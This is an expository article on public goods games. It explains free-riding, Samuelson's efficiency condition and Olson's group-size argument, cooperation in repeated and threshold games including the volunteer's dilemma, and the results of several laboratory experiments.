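# Cooperation in public goods games among self-interested agents: participation games and mechanisms

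## The public goods game and the free-rider problem

A public goods game models a group whose members each decide how much of their own money, time or effort to contribute to something they will all benefit from. The group does best when everyone contributes, but each member does better by contributing nothing and benefiting from what the others contribute, which economists call free-riding. Researchers in economics, political science and biology have applied the model to taxes, trade unions, pollution treaties and shared defence. Much of their work is about when a member who cares only about its own payoff will contribute anyway, and what rules would give it a reason to.

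### What makes a good public

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it does not leave less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can exclude non-payers at a reasonable cost. Street lighting and national defence are public goods, whereas a loaf of bread is both rival and excludable.

Some goods are non-excludable or non-rival, but not both. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because no one can keep other boats away but each fish caught leaves fewer for everyone else. A theatre performance is a club good, because one spectator's enjoyment takes nothing from another's and the theatre can turn away anyone without a ticket. Users of a common-pool resource have a reason to take too much, whereas people who benefit from a public good have a reason to contribute too little. The owner of a club good can charge for access.

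Textbooks usually credit the economist Paul Samuelson with this definition. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, shows that Samuelson's 1954 paper relied on non-rivalry, and that his friend Richard Musgrave first combined non-rivalry with non-excludability in a 1969 paper. The two had disagreed for years over which property mattered more. Musgrave stressed exclusion, since people have no reason to pay for what they will get anyway. Samuelson replied with the example of an uncrowded road. A toll collector could keep non-payers off it, but turning a car away wastes a benefit, because another car would make nobody worse off. Musgrave eventually agreed. Remedies for free-riding that exclude people may likewise raise the money, but they also deny the good to people who could have used it without making anyone else worse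 off.

Few real goods fit the definition perfectly, and Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* calls it "highly restrictive". Lighthouses are a standard example, but Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, qualifies this example by citing Ronald Coase's 1974 study of British lighthouses, whose owners collected fees from ships in port. Whether a good is public can also depend on who is using it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the example of a parade, which is a public good for residents of the tall buildings along the route but a private one for spectators who must buy a seat in the stands. Free-riding also does not require a public good in the strict sense. Health care is both rival and excludable, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, a tax-funded health service still gives people a reason to evade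 the tax.

### The linear game

The standard version of the game has N players, each holding the same number of tokens, e. All of them decide at the same time, without seeing one another's choices, how many tokens to put into a common pot and how many to keep. Every token in the pot then pays m tokens to every player, whether or not that player contributed. Player i, who contributes gᵢ, therefore earns:

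payoff of player i = e − gᵢ + m × (sum of all players' contributions)

The marginal per-capita return, m, is what a contributor gets back from each token it puts in. The game is a dilemma when m is below 1, so that a contributor gets back less than it gave, and m × N is above 1, so that the group as a whole gets back more than it gave. Experimenters often describe the same rule as multiplying the pot by some factor and dividing the result equally, in which case m is the factor divided by N.

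In a game with four players, 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, each token contributed to the pot pays 0.4 to every player, or 1.6 in total. The contributor has a net loss of 0.6, and the other three players gain 1.2 between them.

If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps its tokens while the other three contribute, the pot holds 60, so the contributors earn 0.4 × 60 = 24 each and the free-rider earns 20 + 24 = 44. If nobody contributes, each player is left with 20. The table gives one player's earnings for every number of full contributors among the other three.

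| Other players who contribute all 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row the player earns 12 more by keeping its tokens. Contributing only some of them also earns less than keeping them all, because each token contributed reduces the player's earnings by a net 0.6, however many are already in the pot. Contributing nothing is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do.

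If everyone reasoned like that, all four players would end up with 20, though they would all prefer 32. But no single player can choose between 20 and 32, because each player picks only the column of the table and the others' choices fix the row. Olson made the same argument about large associations. One member who stops paying dues does not noticeably raise anyone else's burden, so that member has no reason to think that leaving would drive others out. The argument would fail if the other players could observe the choice and respond to it, as they can when the same group plays again.

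Nash equilibrium is a weaker notion than dominance. It is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. When nobody contributes, a player who switches to contributing 20 drops from 20 to 8, so zero contributions are an equilibrium. Full contribution is not an equilibrium, because a player who stops contributing goes from 32 to 44. Because contributing nothing is dominant, zero contributions are the only equilibrium. A dominant choice is best whatever the other players do, but in other games an equilibrium choice may be best only if the others keep to theirs. Those games may also have several equilibria, some much better for the group than others.

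These payoffs have the structure of a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that not every free-rider problem has this structure. For example, a taxpayer may gain by not paying for a police force that millions of others already fund, but the same person may gain by joining a local vigilante group if there is no police force. Refusing to contribute is therefore not dominant, though the police may still be underfunded. In the four-player example, refusing is dominant because the return stays at 0.4 for every token. It may not be dominant when the first units of a good are worth far more than later ones.

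### Efficiency and Samuelson's condition

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Zero contributions are inefficient because full contribution would raise each of the four players' earnings from 20 to 32 tokens. When there is one free-rider, moving to full contribution would raise total earnings from 116 to 128 tokens, but the free-rider would lose 12. If the players can pay one another, the three contributors, who would gain 8 each, could cover that loss out of their combined gain of 24 and still come out ahead. Where such payments are possible, an efficient outcome must have the largest possible total earnings.

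Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good is efficient. One adds up what a further unit would be worth to each person who would enjoy it, and compares the sum with the cost of producing that unit. At the efficient amount the two are equal:

marginal benefit to person 1 + … + marginal benefit to person N = marginal cost

Everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so their benefits add up. With a private good such as a loaf of bread, only the buyer's benefit counts against the cost. In the four-player game, each token contributed costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. This is true of every token, so it is efficient for the players to contribute everything they have. But each player, deciding alone, compares only their own benefit of 0.4 with the cost of 1.

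The result is less extreme when each additional unit of the good brings a smaller benefit. Suppose that four neighbours each value a first street lamp at 40, a second at 30, a third at 20, a fourth at 10 and a fifth at nothing, and that a lamp costs 35. Together they value the first four lamps at 160, 120, 80 and 40, so all four are worth buying. A neighbour acting alone would buy at most one lamp, because a second is worth only 30 to her. Once one neighbour has bought a lamp, the others will buy none, so the street ends up with one lamp instead of four.

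Samuelson's condition identifies the efficient amount but does not provide a way to reach it. A planner would need to know how much each neighbour values each lamp, and neighbours who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to understate that value.

### What self-interest assumes

The prediction that nobody contributes assumes that each player maximizes its own expected payoff, using the payoffs the game specifies. Such a player is indifferent to the others and would not give up any of its own payoff to help or harm them. It considers future rounds, fines and loss of reputation whenever these affect its payoff, so it may free-ride under one set of rules and contribute under another.

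Real people often have motives besides self-interest, and in experiments they usually contribute something. In the four-player example, a contributor gives up 0.6 tokens and the others gain 1.2 in total, so a player would contribute if it valued a token for someone else at more than half a token for itself. Economists did not always regard selfishness as the natural assumption. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear statement in English of the free-riding argument in a footnote Musgrave published in 1939, when some writers dismissed people who would not pay as a "pathological group". Musgrave thought that both selfish and altruistic motives drive political action. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance only in 1964.

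Motives other than self-interest can also discourage cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aversion to being a "sucker" whose payments let others free-ride, which can stop people from contributing even when contributing would benefit them. Altruism does not necessarily change the standard for efficiency. Ley's *Optimal Provision of Public Goods with Altruistic Individuals* shows that Samuelson's condition still holds when each person cares about a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction.

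### Olson's claim about large groups

Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interests unless their group is quite small, or unless coercion or some other special device makes them do so. Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as a single person acts on hers. Olson thought his claim held even for a large group whose members agreed unanimously on the goal and the means, and wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". As evidence, he pointed out that no major state in modern history had been able to live on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism and a shared culture. David Hume had similarly observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, since each will try to lay the whole burden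 on the others.

Olson gave three reasons why group size matters. In a larger group, each member gets a smaller fraction of the total benefit, so the reward for acting is smaller. Any one member or handful of members is also less likely to gain enough to cover the cost. Finally, a larger group costs more to organise.

Olson classified groups not only by size but also by how much individual members gain from the good and whether they notice who is paying. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone, as each neighbour does with the first street lamp. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains that much, but members notice whether others are paying, and the good may or may not be provided. In a "latent" group, nobody notices whether others are paying. Olson thought people in such a group would pay only if given a "selective incentive", a penalty or reward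 that depends on what the individual does, such as cheaper insurance for those who join a union.

Olson's first reason applies more to some goods than to others. Suppose the four-player group grows to eight. If the factor that multiplies the pot stays at 1.6, m falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and each member has less reason to contribute. If the good is a lamp that shines as brightly on eight houses as on four, m stays at 0.4 and each token now yields 3.2 for the group. Contributing nothing is dominant in both cases, but the incentive to contribute weakens only in the first, where the larger group dilutes the benefit. Olson conceded in a footnote that a large group might get a little of a very cheap good because one member found it worth buying, but he judged such cases empirically trivial. Later theorists have found conditions under which larger groups do at least as well as small ones.

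### Three meanings of participation

Writers on public goods use "participation" for at least three different decisions, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

In some public goods games, the group gets the good only if enough members contribute, and those who do not contribute still benefit from it. Suppose that in the four-player example the pot pays out only if at least three players put in their 20 tokens, and that players lose whatever they put into a pot that fails. A player who expects exactly two others to contribute earns 24 by contributing and 20 by holding back, because that player's contribution decides whether the pot pays out. Contributing nothing is therefore no longer a dominant strategy.

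In other models, players decide whether to enter the game. A player who stays out earns a fixed outside payoff and gets nothing from the good, like someone who forages alone instead of joining a hunting party. If the outside payoff is 25 tokens, staying out is better than being in a group where nobody contributes and each member earns 20, but worse than being in one where everybody contributes and each member earns 32.

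Treaties and other binding schemes also require players to decide whether to join. Members must contribute, while outsiders benefit without any obligation. If three of the four players join a scheme that requires members to contribute all their tokens, they earn 24 each and the outsider earns 44. If the outsider joined too, its earnings would fall to 32. The three members still earn more than the 20 they would have with no scheme, so the outsider can hope that they will go ahead even if it stays out.

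## When contributing pays: large private stakes and repeated play

In the four-player game, each token in the pot returned only 0.4 to the player who gave it, and the players met only once. If either condition changes, a self-interested player may contribute without a fine, tax or contract. It may have such a large stake in the good that it gains by providing some of it alone. Or it may expect to meet the same players again, and to lose more from their later refusals to contribute than it gains by free-riding now.

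### Privileged groups

In the linear game, the size of the private stake is m. Bogatov (2018), in *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game*, analyzes a version where the group can raise m by investing. Once m is above 1, self-interested players contribute everything they have. If m were 1.2, a player who put in 20 tokens would get back 24 even if nobody else gave anything.

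Only one player needs a stake that large. Suppose one of the four gets 1.2 from each token in the pot, while the other three still get 0.4. That player contributes all 20 tokens and earns 24. The others keep their tokens and earn 28 each. The four are then a privileged group in Olson's sense, because one member is willing to provide the good alone. That member can easily end up worse off than the rest, and Olson wrote of the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

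When later units are worth less than the first, as with the street lamps, a player with a large stake buys some of the good and then stops. Suppose two players hold 10 tokens each and a unit of the good costs one token. A player who keeps x tokens when there are y units of the good has a payoff of x + b ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm and b measures how much the player cares about the good. A little more of the good is worth b / y per unit, so a player acting alone buys until b / y falls to the price of 1, at y = b.

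Suppose Ann has b = 2 and Bea has b = 3. Bea buys 3 units. With 3 units already there, Ann values more of the good at only 2/3 of a token per unit, so she pays nothing. They can't share the cost in equilibrium either, because if Ann paid for one unit, Bea would buy two, and Ann would then gain by taking her token back. Samuelson's condition, 2/y + 3/y = 1, gives an efficient amount of 5 units. Bea's payoff is about 10.3 and Ann's is about 12.2, and their total of 22.5 is about half a token less than it would be with 5 units.

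If ten more players like Ann joined, Bea would still buy 3 units, but the efficient amount would rise to 25. The larger group would get no less of the good than the smaller one, but it would fall much further short of the efficient amount.

Somebody always contributes because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. If the payoff were x + b ln(1 + y) instead, Bea would buy 2 units, but a group in which nobody's b exceeded 1 would buy none.

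### Who contributes when incomes differ

In that example, a player's income did not affect how much of the good the player wanted. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) analysed a more general model in which each person divides an income between private consumption and a gift to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. They found that the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium under very weak assumptions.

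Richer people in this model generally want more of both the private and the public good. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) show in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* that if everyone also has the same tastes, people with incomes below a critical level give nothing, and everyone above it gives away all their income over that level. All contributors therefore have the same private consumption and are equally well off, however unequal their incomes were.

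Suppose three people have incomes of 50, 40 and 12, and each person's payoff is her private consumption multiplied by the amount of the public good. Each gains by giving more as long as her private consumption exceeds the amount of the good. In equilibrium, the first gives 20 and the second gives 10, so the good amounts to 30 and each of them keeps 30. The third gives nothing because her income of 12 is already less than the amount of the good.

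If 5 moves from the first person to the second, each has 45 and gives 15, so there are still 30 units of the good and each contributor still keeps 30. Bergstrom and colleagues proved that, in general, a small redistribution among contributors does not change the amount of the good. This neutrality fails if someone loses more than she was giving. If 15 instead moves from the second person to the first, the second has 25 and stops contributing, while the first has 65 and gives 32.5.

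The same reasoning applies to taxes. If a government takes 5 from each contributor and spends the 10 on the good, each contributor gives 5 less and the total stays at 30. If it takes 6 from the third person instead, the contributors together give only 4 less, and the total rises to 32. The third person is worse off, but Faias and colleagues cite work by Cornes and Sandler in which everybody gains. If several non-contributors each give a dollar to a contributor, the contributors buy more of the good, and the increase may be worth more than a dollar to each non-contributor.

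Exact neutrality depends on the details of the model. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it fails when contributors take account of how their gifts change the relative prices of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg find that when people's circumstances are private information, a gift from elsewhere can reduce other contributions by more or less than its own value. Faias and colleagues credit James Andreoni with the prediction that only the richest contribute in a large population. This is harder to square with experience, because many charities rely on small gifts from people of ordinary means.

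### Playing again with the same people

When no one's stake is large enough, repetition may still give players a reason to contribute. Taylor (1987), in *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, used this possibility to challenge Hobbes's argument that only a state can provide basic public goods. He granted that a single round may be a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the round is repeated indefinitely, players can base their choices on what the others did before, and contributing can then be rational even for purely self-interested players.

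Suppose the same four players meet again with probability δ after every round, and all can see what everyone contributed. They follow the grim trigger strategy. Each contributes everything until someone contributes less, and then contributes nothing in every later round.

A player who keeps its 20 tokens earns 44 that round instead of 32, a gain of 12. In every later round it earns 20 instead of 32, a loss of 12. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), which is at least 1 when δ is at least 0.5. In that case, keeping the tokens does not raise the player's expected total earnings.

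For any group size and return, the gain from holding back is 1 − m per token, and the loss in each later round is mN − 1 per token. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium if

1 − m ≤ (mN − 1) × δ / (1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (1 − m) / (m(N − 1))

Withholding only a few tokens would trigger the same response for a smaller gain. The threat is credible because once the others have stopped contributing, a player does best to stop as well. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, meaning that no player would gain by abandoning the strategy at any point, even after a defection.

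The condition hardly depends on group size. If the pot always multiplies contributions by 1.6, the required δ is 0.5 for four players and 0.57 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.625 however large the group. This calculation assumes that every member notices a single defection and responds to it. In Olson's latent groups, nobody would notice, so the result is consistent with his pessimism about large groups.

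### Why cooperation is only one possibility

Contributing nothing in every round is also an equilibrium for any δ, because no player can gain by contributing alone if the others will never respond. There are many other equilibria. For example, if δ is at least 0.75, three players can contribute everything in every round while the fourth never contributes. The three keep contributing if a lapse by any of them would end the arrangement, because each earns 24 a round under it and would earn only 20 after it collapsed.

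The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, or likely enough to meet again, almost any set of average payoffs can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The payoffs must be ones that some pattern of contributions could produce, and each player must get at least what it can secure alone, which is 20 in this game. Repetition therefore makes full contribution possible, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is more likely than the other outcomes.

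*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) examines how people play when theory allows many outcomes. It pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in two-player Prisoner's Dilemmas, some played once and others repeated with a fixed chance of continuing. In treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, 49% of players cooperated in the first round by the seventh game, compared with 14% in treatments where it could not. Cooperation was still very low in some of the treatments that allowed it.

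They found that much of the difference came from how sure a player must be of the others before cooperating is worth the risk. The same calculation for the four-player public goods game shows why groups have a harder time than pairs. Suppose δ is 5/6, so players expect five more rounds, and a player thinks each of the others will either follow the grim trigger or never contribute. By contributing, this player loses 12 in the first round and gains 12 in each later round only if all three others are following the grim trigger. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if the player puts the chance that all three are at 20% or more, which requires about 58% confidence in each. With only one other player, 20% confidence would be enough.

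### A known last round

If everyone knows that the game will end after round ten, repetition gives players no reason to contribute. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so each player keeps their tokens. Nothing a player does in round nine can therefore affect round ten, so everyone keeps their tokens in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This holds for any known number of rounds, however large.

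People in experiments often cooperate for much of such a game anyway. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that self-interested players may do so if they are slightly unsure about each other. In its main model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's last move. Row is in fact self-interested, but if Row ever defected unprovoked, Column would realize this and both would defect from then on. Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, and Column cooperates too because it can count on Row to reciprocate.

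The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt, not the length of the game. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 1. If Column puts the chance of tit-for-tat at 10%, the proof guarantees cooperation whenever more than 73 rounds remain, at least in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. In a game of 1,000 rounds, this guarantee covers the first 927. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so cooperation may well last longer.

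It is enough for Row to be unsure whether Column has the doubt, even if Column does not. Row will then keep up the pretence, and Column will gain by going along with it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a small doubt about when the game ends can also sustain cooperation. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted play well.

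All these results are for two players. In a large group, a reputation for reciprocity benefits a member less, because the others have less reason to change their behavior because of one person.

### Detecting and punishing a defector

The grim trigger also works badly when players can be mistaken about what happened. Suppose the four players see only a report on whether everyone contributed, and in 10% of rounds it wrongly shows a shortfall. With δ at 0.9, cooperation survives from one round to the next with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is still above 0.5, so contributing remains in each player's interest. But the first false report ends cooperation for good, which reduces each player's expected gain from cooperation over the whole game from 120 tokens to 63.

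Errors do more damage in large groups. If 100 players contribute to a pot that multiplies contributions by 1.6, and the report has a 2% chance of missing any given player's contribution, only 13% of reports will be free of error. Under the grim trigger, full contribution is an equilibrium only if cooperation survives each round with a probability of at least about 62%, so the strategy cannot sustain full contribution here, however likely the group is to meet again.

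A milder response to defection sacrifices less of the gain from cooperation. In the four-player game with δ at 0.9 and no errors, everyone can deter defection by stopping contributions for two rounds and then resuming, since a defector gains 12 and expects to lose about 20.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that players with imperfect information can still, in theory, do better than in a single round. How much better depends on details such as whether they all see the same signals.

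Withdrawing contributions to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with an exchange between two people, where one can refuse to deal with a cheat. If one of the four players stops contributing, the other three still earn 24 each if they continue, but only 20 if they stop too. In a group of eight with m still at 0.4, the seven remaining contributors would earn 56 each, and each would give up 36 to punish one free-rider. They would all be better off forgiving the defection and cooperating again, but a player who expects to be forgiven has little reason not to defect. Fines aimed only at the defector would avoid this problem, but the basic game doesn't include them.

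### Experiments with known and random endings

Experimenters can test the effect of repetition by giving some groups a fixed last round and letting chance end the game for others. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, divided 180 students into fixed groups of four. In each round, every student had five tokens. A token was worth $1 if kept and paid $0.50 to every member of the group if contributed. A third of the groups knew they would play six rounds, and a third knew they would play eleven. For the rest, the experimenters rolled a die after each round and stopped on a six, so δ was 5/6. Since m was 0.5, full contribution is an equilibrium for these groups if δ is at least 1/3.

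The table gives the average contribution out of five tokens.

| Round | Six rounds, known | Eleven rounds, known | Random ending | Random-ending groups still playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 8 | – | 1.65 | 2.35 | 5 |
| 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 | 3 |

Contributions in all three treatments began at about half of the tokens and did not differ significantly in the first five rounds. They then fell as a known ending approached, but held up where the ending was random. Over all rounds, groups with a random ending contributed an average of 2.72 tokens, compared with 2.07 for groups with a known ending. Few random-ending groups lasted long, so their figures for the late rounds are based on very little data. The more generous groups might also have happened to get die rolls that kept them playing, but the groups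 that lasted had contributed slightly less than the others in the first three rounds.

Students whose game ended at random still contributed far less than the full amount, and their behavior did not much resemble the grim trigger strategy. When the ending was known, students gave more after the rest of their group had given more, but Anderson and colleagues found no significant response of this kind when the ending was random. The prospect of more rounds seems to have kept contributions up without players visibly rewarding or punishing one another.

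Two earlier studies, which Anderson and colleagues summarise, found weaker effects. Tan and Wei (2014) compared groups of five that played ten rounds with groups that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Average contributions did not differ significantly, though they dropped steeply near the end in the ten-round groups. In *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (2017), Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues gave people much more practice. Each person played 15 games in groups of two or four, with new partners for each game. Games either lasted exactly five rounds or had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, which also gives five rounds on average. Across all treatments the random ending made no significant difference, but it raised contributions in the four-player treatment closest to Anderson's.

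In two-player games, people seem to respond much more strongly to the chance of another round once they have had practice. From their pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% adds 14 percentage points to first-round cooperation in the first game people play, and 61 points by the fifteenth. The students in Anderson's experiment played only one game.

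Dal Bó and Fréchette also review evidence that much of the cooperation in repeated games is self-interested. Reuben and Suetens let players choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players defected more often in the last round. Dreber and colleagues found that, when cooperation could be an equilibrium, people who gave away more money in a separate task were no more likely to cooperate. Most of the players they surveyed said they had mainly tried to earn the most points in the long run.

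## Threshold participation games: contributing when one may be decisive

In the linear game, every token in the pot adds the same amount to each player's payoff, however many are already there. Other goods are provided only if contributions reach a threshold. A half-built bridge is useless, and a petition that needs 1,000 signatures achieves nothing with 900. A self-interested player may contribute to such a good even in a single round and without an unusually large stake, because its contribution may decide whether the group gets the good.

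The standard model comes from Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). Each of n players decides whether to contribute, at a fixed cost c, without seeing what the others choose. If at least k players contribute, everyone gets a benefit worth 1, including non-contributors. If fewer than k contribute, nobody gets the benefit and contributions are not refunded. The cost c is between 0 and 1, so each player would rather contribute than go without the good.

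*Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) gives the example of a manager who asks the staff for two trade union representatives. Everyone wants representation but would rather somebody else did the job. Suppose there are four colleagues (n = 4), two must volunteer (k = 2), representation is worth 1 to each colleague, and volunteering costs 0.2 (c = 0.2) even if too few come forward.

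### Equilibria with exactly enough contributors

A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 others contribute. The player who makes it is then pivotal.

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than k − 1 | −c | 0 |
| Exactly k − 1 | 1 − c | 0 |
| k or more | 1 − c | 1 |

Contributing costs the player c in every row but brings a benefit of 1 only in the middle row. A self-interested player therefore contributes if it thinks its chance of being pivotal is greater than c. In the office, volunteering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks there is more than a 20% chance that exactly one colleague will volunteer.

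Suppose all four expect the same two colleagues to volunteer. Each of the two gets 0.8 and would get nothing by backing out. The other two get 1 and would only lose 0.2 by volunteering. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it is efficient because the group gets the good with the fewest possible volunteers. Having one or three volunteers is not an equilibrium, because any volunteer could save 0.2 by withdrawing without changing whether the group gets the good.

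Nobody volunteering is also an equilibrium, because a lone volunteer would lose 0.2 and achieve nothing. The same is true whenever k is above 1. This game has one equilibrium in which the group fails and six in which it succeeds, one for each possible pair. Each colleague would rather be outside the pair than in it, and the rules don't favour any pair.

### When nobody knows who will contribute

If the colleagues are all alike and can't agree on a pair, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which each volunteers with the same probability p. Players leave a choice to chance only if both options have the same expected payoff, so the chance of being pivotal must equal c:

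C(n − 1, k − 1) × p^(k − 1) × (1 − p)^(n − k) = c

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 contributors from the n − 1 other players. For the four colleagues, the condition is 3p(1 − p)² = 0.2.

The chance of being pivotal is zero if the others never volunteer or always do, and it peaks at 0.44 when p is one third. It equals the cost of volunteering, 0.2, near p = 0.08 and p = 0.69. At the higher value, the group finds its two representatives about 91% of the time and each colleague's expected payoff is 0.77. At the lower value, it succeeds about 3% of the time and the expected payoff is 0.02. If volunteering cost more than 0.44, the chance of being pivotal could never equal the cost, and the only symmetric equilibrium would be the one in which nobody volunteers.

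Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, point out that only the higher solution is stable. If people volunteer slightly more often than 69% of the time, each is less likely to be pivotal and has a reason to hold back, which brings the rate down. Near 8%, a small increase instead makes each volunteer more likely to be pivotal, which draws in more volunteers, and a small decrease discourages them. The lower solution is therefore a tipping point between a group that usually succeeds and one in which nobody volunteers.

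Even in the better equilibrium, the group does worse than it would if its four members agreed on which two should contribute. With that agreement, the group always succeeds and the average payoff is 0.9. In the equilibrium, an average of about 2.8 people volunteer when only two are needed, and the group still fails about 9% of the time.

### Larger groups

When one contribution is enough, the game is what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. *Let George Do It* describes how one person's sacrifice benefits a group of any size, but each member of a larger group may be more inclined to leave it to someone else.

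Nobody contributing is not an equilibrium here, because a player who expected it would volunteer and get 1 − c instead of nothing. A player is pivotal if none of the n − 1 others volunteers, so the condition for a symmetric equilibrium is

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = c, or p = 1 − c^(1/(n − 1))

When c is 0.2, each player volunteers 80% of the time in a pair, 42% in a group of four and 16% in a group of ten. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 4% to 12% and then 17%, and approaches 20% in very large groups. This is because each player must face the same 20% chance that all the others will hold back, whatever the group's size. The group fails if that player holds back too, which is more likely in a larger group. Each player's expected payoff stays at 0.8, which anyone can guarantee by volunteering.

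When k is above 1, larger groups also have lower payoffs. Adding players increases the number of potential contributors, but each contributes less often. Nöldeke and Peña proved that if k and c stay the same, the second effect always outweighs the first in the best symmetric equilibrium, so every added player lowers both the chance of success and each player's expected payoff. In some cases, both fall to zero at a definite group size. The table shows an example in which the good requires six contributors and c is 0.2.

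| Players | Chance that each contributes | Chance that the group gets the good |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 96% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 80% |
| 15 | 41% | 63% |
| 22 | 25% | 47% |
| 23 | 0% | 0% |

With 23 players, the chance of being pivotal is below 0.2, the cost of contributing, however often the others contribute, so the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Yet the good would be worth 23 to the group, and the six contributions needed to provide it would cost only 1.2.

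Such a collapse happens only if the cost of contributing, c, is high enough. As the group grows, the highest possible chance of being pivotal falls towards a limit of about 0.18 when k is 6 and 0.37 when k is 2. If c is below the limit, some players contribute however large the group is. When k is 2 and c is 0.2, the chance of success falls from 96% with three players to 91% with four, but it never falls below 72% in larger groups. If c is very low, large groups spend more in total as they grow, but succeed less often.

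Nöldeke and Peña see their theorems as confirming Olson's claim about large groups. The theorems do support his claim for groups of identical players who can't coordinate, except that Olson expected large groups to get almost nothing, and these groups may still succeed most of the time. But the decline comes from uncertainty about who will contribute. If everyone knows which six players will contribute, those six have the same reason to do so in a group of 10,000 as in a group of seven.

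The theorems also assume that every player knows the others' exact costs of contributing. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost, which can reverse part of the result. According to Nöldeke and Peña, Johnson (2002) found that in a volunteer's dilemma where costs and benefits are private information, expected payoffs rise with group size, while the chance of success may rise or fall.

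Finally, the number of contributors needed may grow with the group. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies organised groups that need some fraction of their members to take part, where each member's cost is private. As these groups grow, their chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls.

### Experiments on volunteering

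In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 people played the game 20 times. Everyone got 1 if at least one person volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2. As the theory predicted, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, although the theory predicted the opposite.

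Goeree and colleagues explain this with quantal response equilibrium, in which players usually choose the better option but make mistakes, especially when the two options pay nearly the same. *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* refits this model to their data and gets nearly identical estimates. The table shows the volunteering rate and the chance that no one volunteers under both the fitted model and the Nash equilibrium.

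| Group size | Nash: each volunteers | Nash: no volunteer | Fitted: each volunteers | Fitted: no volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

Mistakes pull volunteering rates towards 50%. The Nash rate is low in large groups, so mistakes there add volunteers, and the group needs only one. In groups of 12, raising the rate from 12% to 20% cuts the chance that nobody volunteers by about two thirds.

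Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each made one decision in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. If anyone volunteered, everyone in the group got €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At a cost of €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three, close to the predicted 29%. In the larger groups the rate stayed between 20% and 23%, although the prediction was 5% for groups of 15 and under 1% for the group of 103.

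Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, whereas only 67% of the groups of three did when volunteering cost €5, and 41% when it cost €8. Only one group of each of the two largest sizes played at each cost, but with a fifth of the members volunteering, groups that large were very unlikely to have no volunteer. In the group of 103, about 22 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided.

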